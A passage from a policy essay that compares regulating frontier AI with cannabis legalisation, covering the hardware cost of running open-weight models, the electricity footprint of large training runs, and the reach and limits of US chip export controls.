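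Running a model costs more than copying it. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least seven, which would cost about $240,000 at the average price Megaspeed paid for its chips. Most users would rent chips instead, so a regulator could require cloud companies to check customers who run the largest open-weight models. Smaller models would still run on equipment that people own.

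Frontier AI developers are easier to find than cannabis growers, who can hide a crop in a suburban house. Training a model on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example takes well over 100 megawatts, far more than a house can draw, and few developers could use that much power without an electricity company knowing.

Colorado's cannabis users switched to legal shops because the shops sold what most of them already wanted. Most AI users would probably choose a licensed model for the same reason. But people who want help with an attack want something licensed providers refuse to supply, so better legal products will not persuade them to switch. The share of AI use that goes through licensed companies would therefore be a poor measure of success.

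Washington would also have the problem Nebraska had with Colorado, because other countries may permit what it wants to prevent. Nebraska's police could stop cars carrying cannabis on the interstate, but people can download a model's weights. The United States can act against foreign developers at the source mainly by limiting the chips they train on. Chip controls have slowed Chinese developers, despite smuggling and rented computing power, but those developers still release open-weight models within months of the American leaders.
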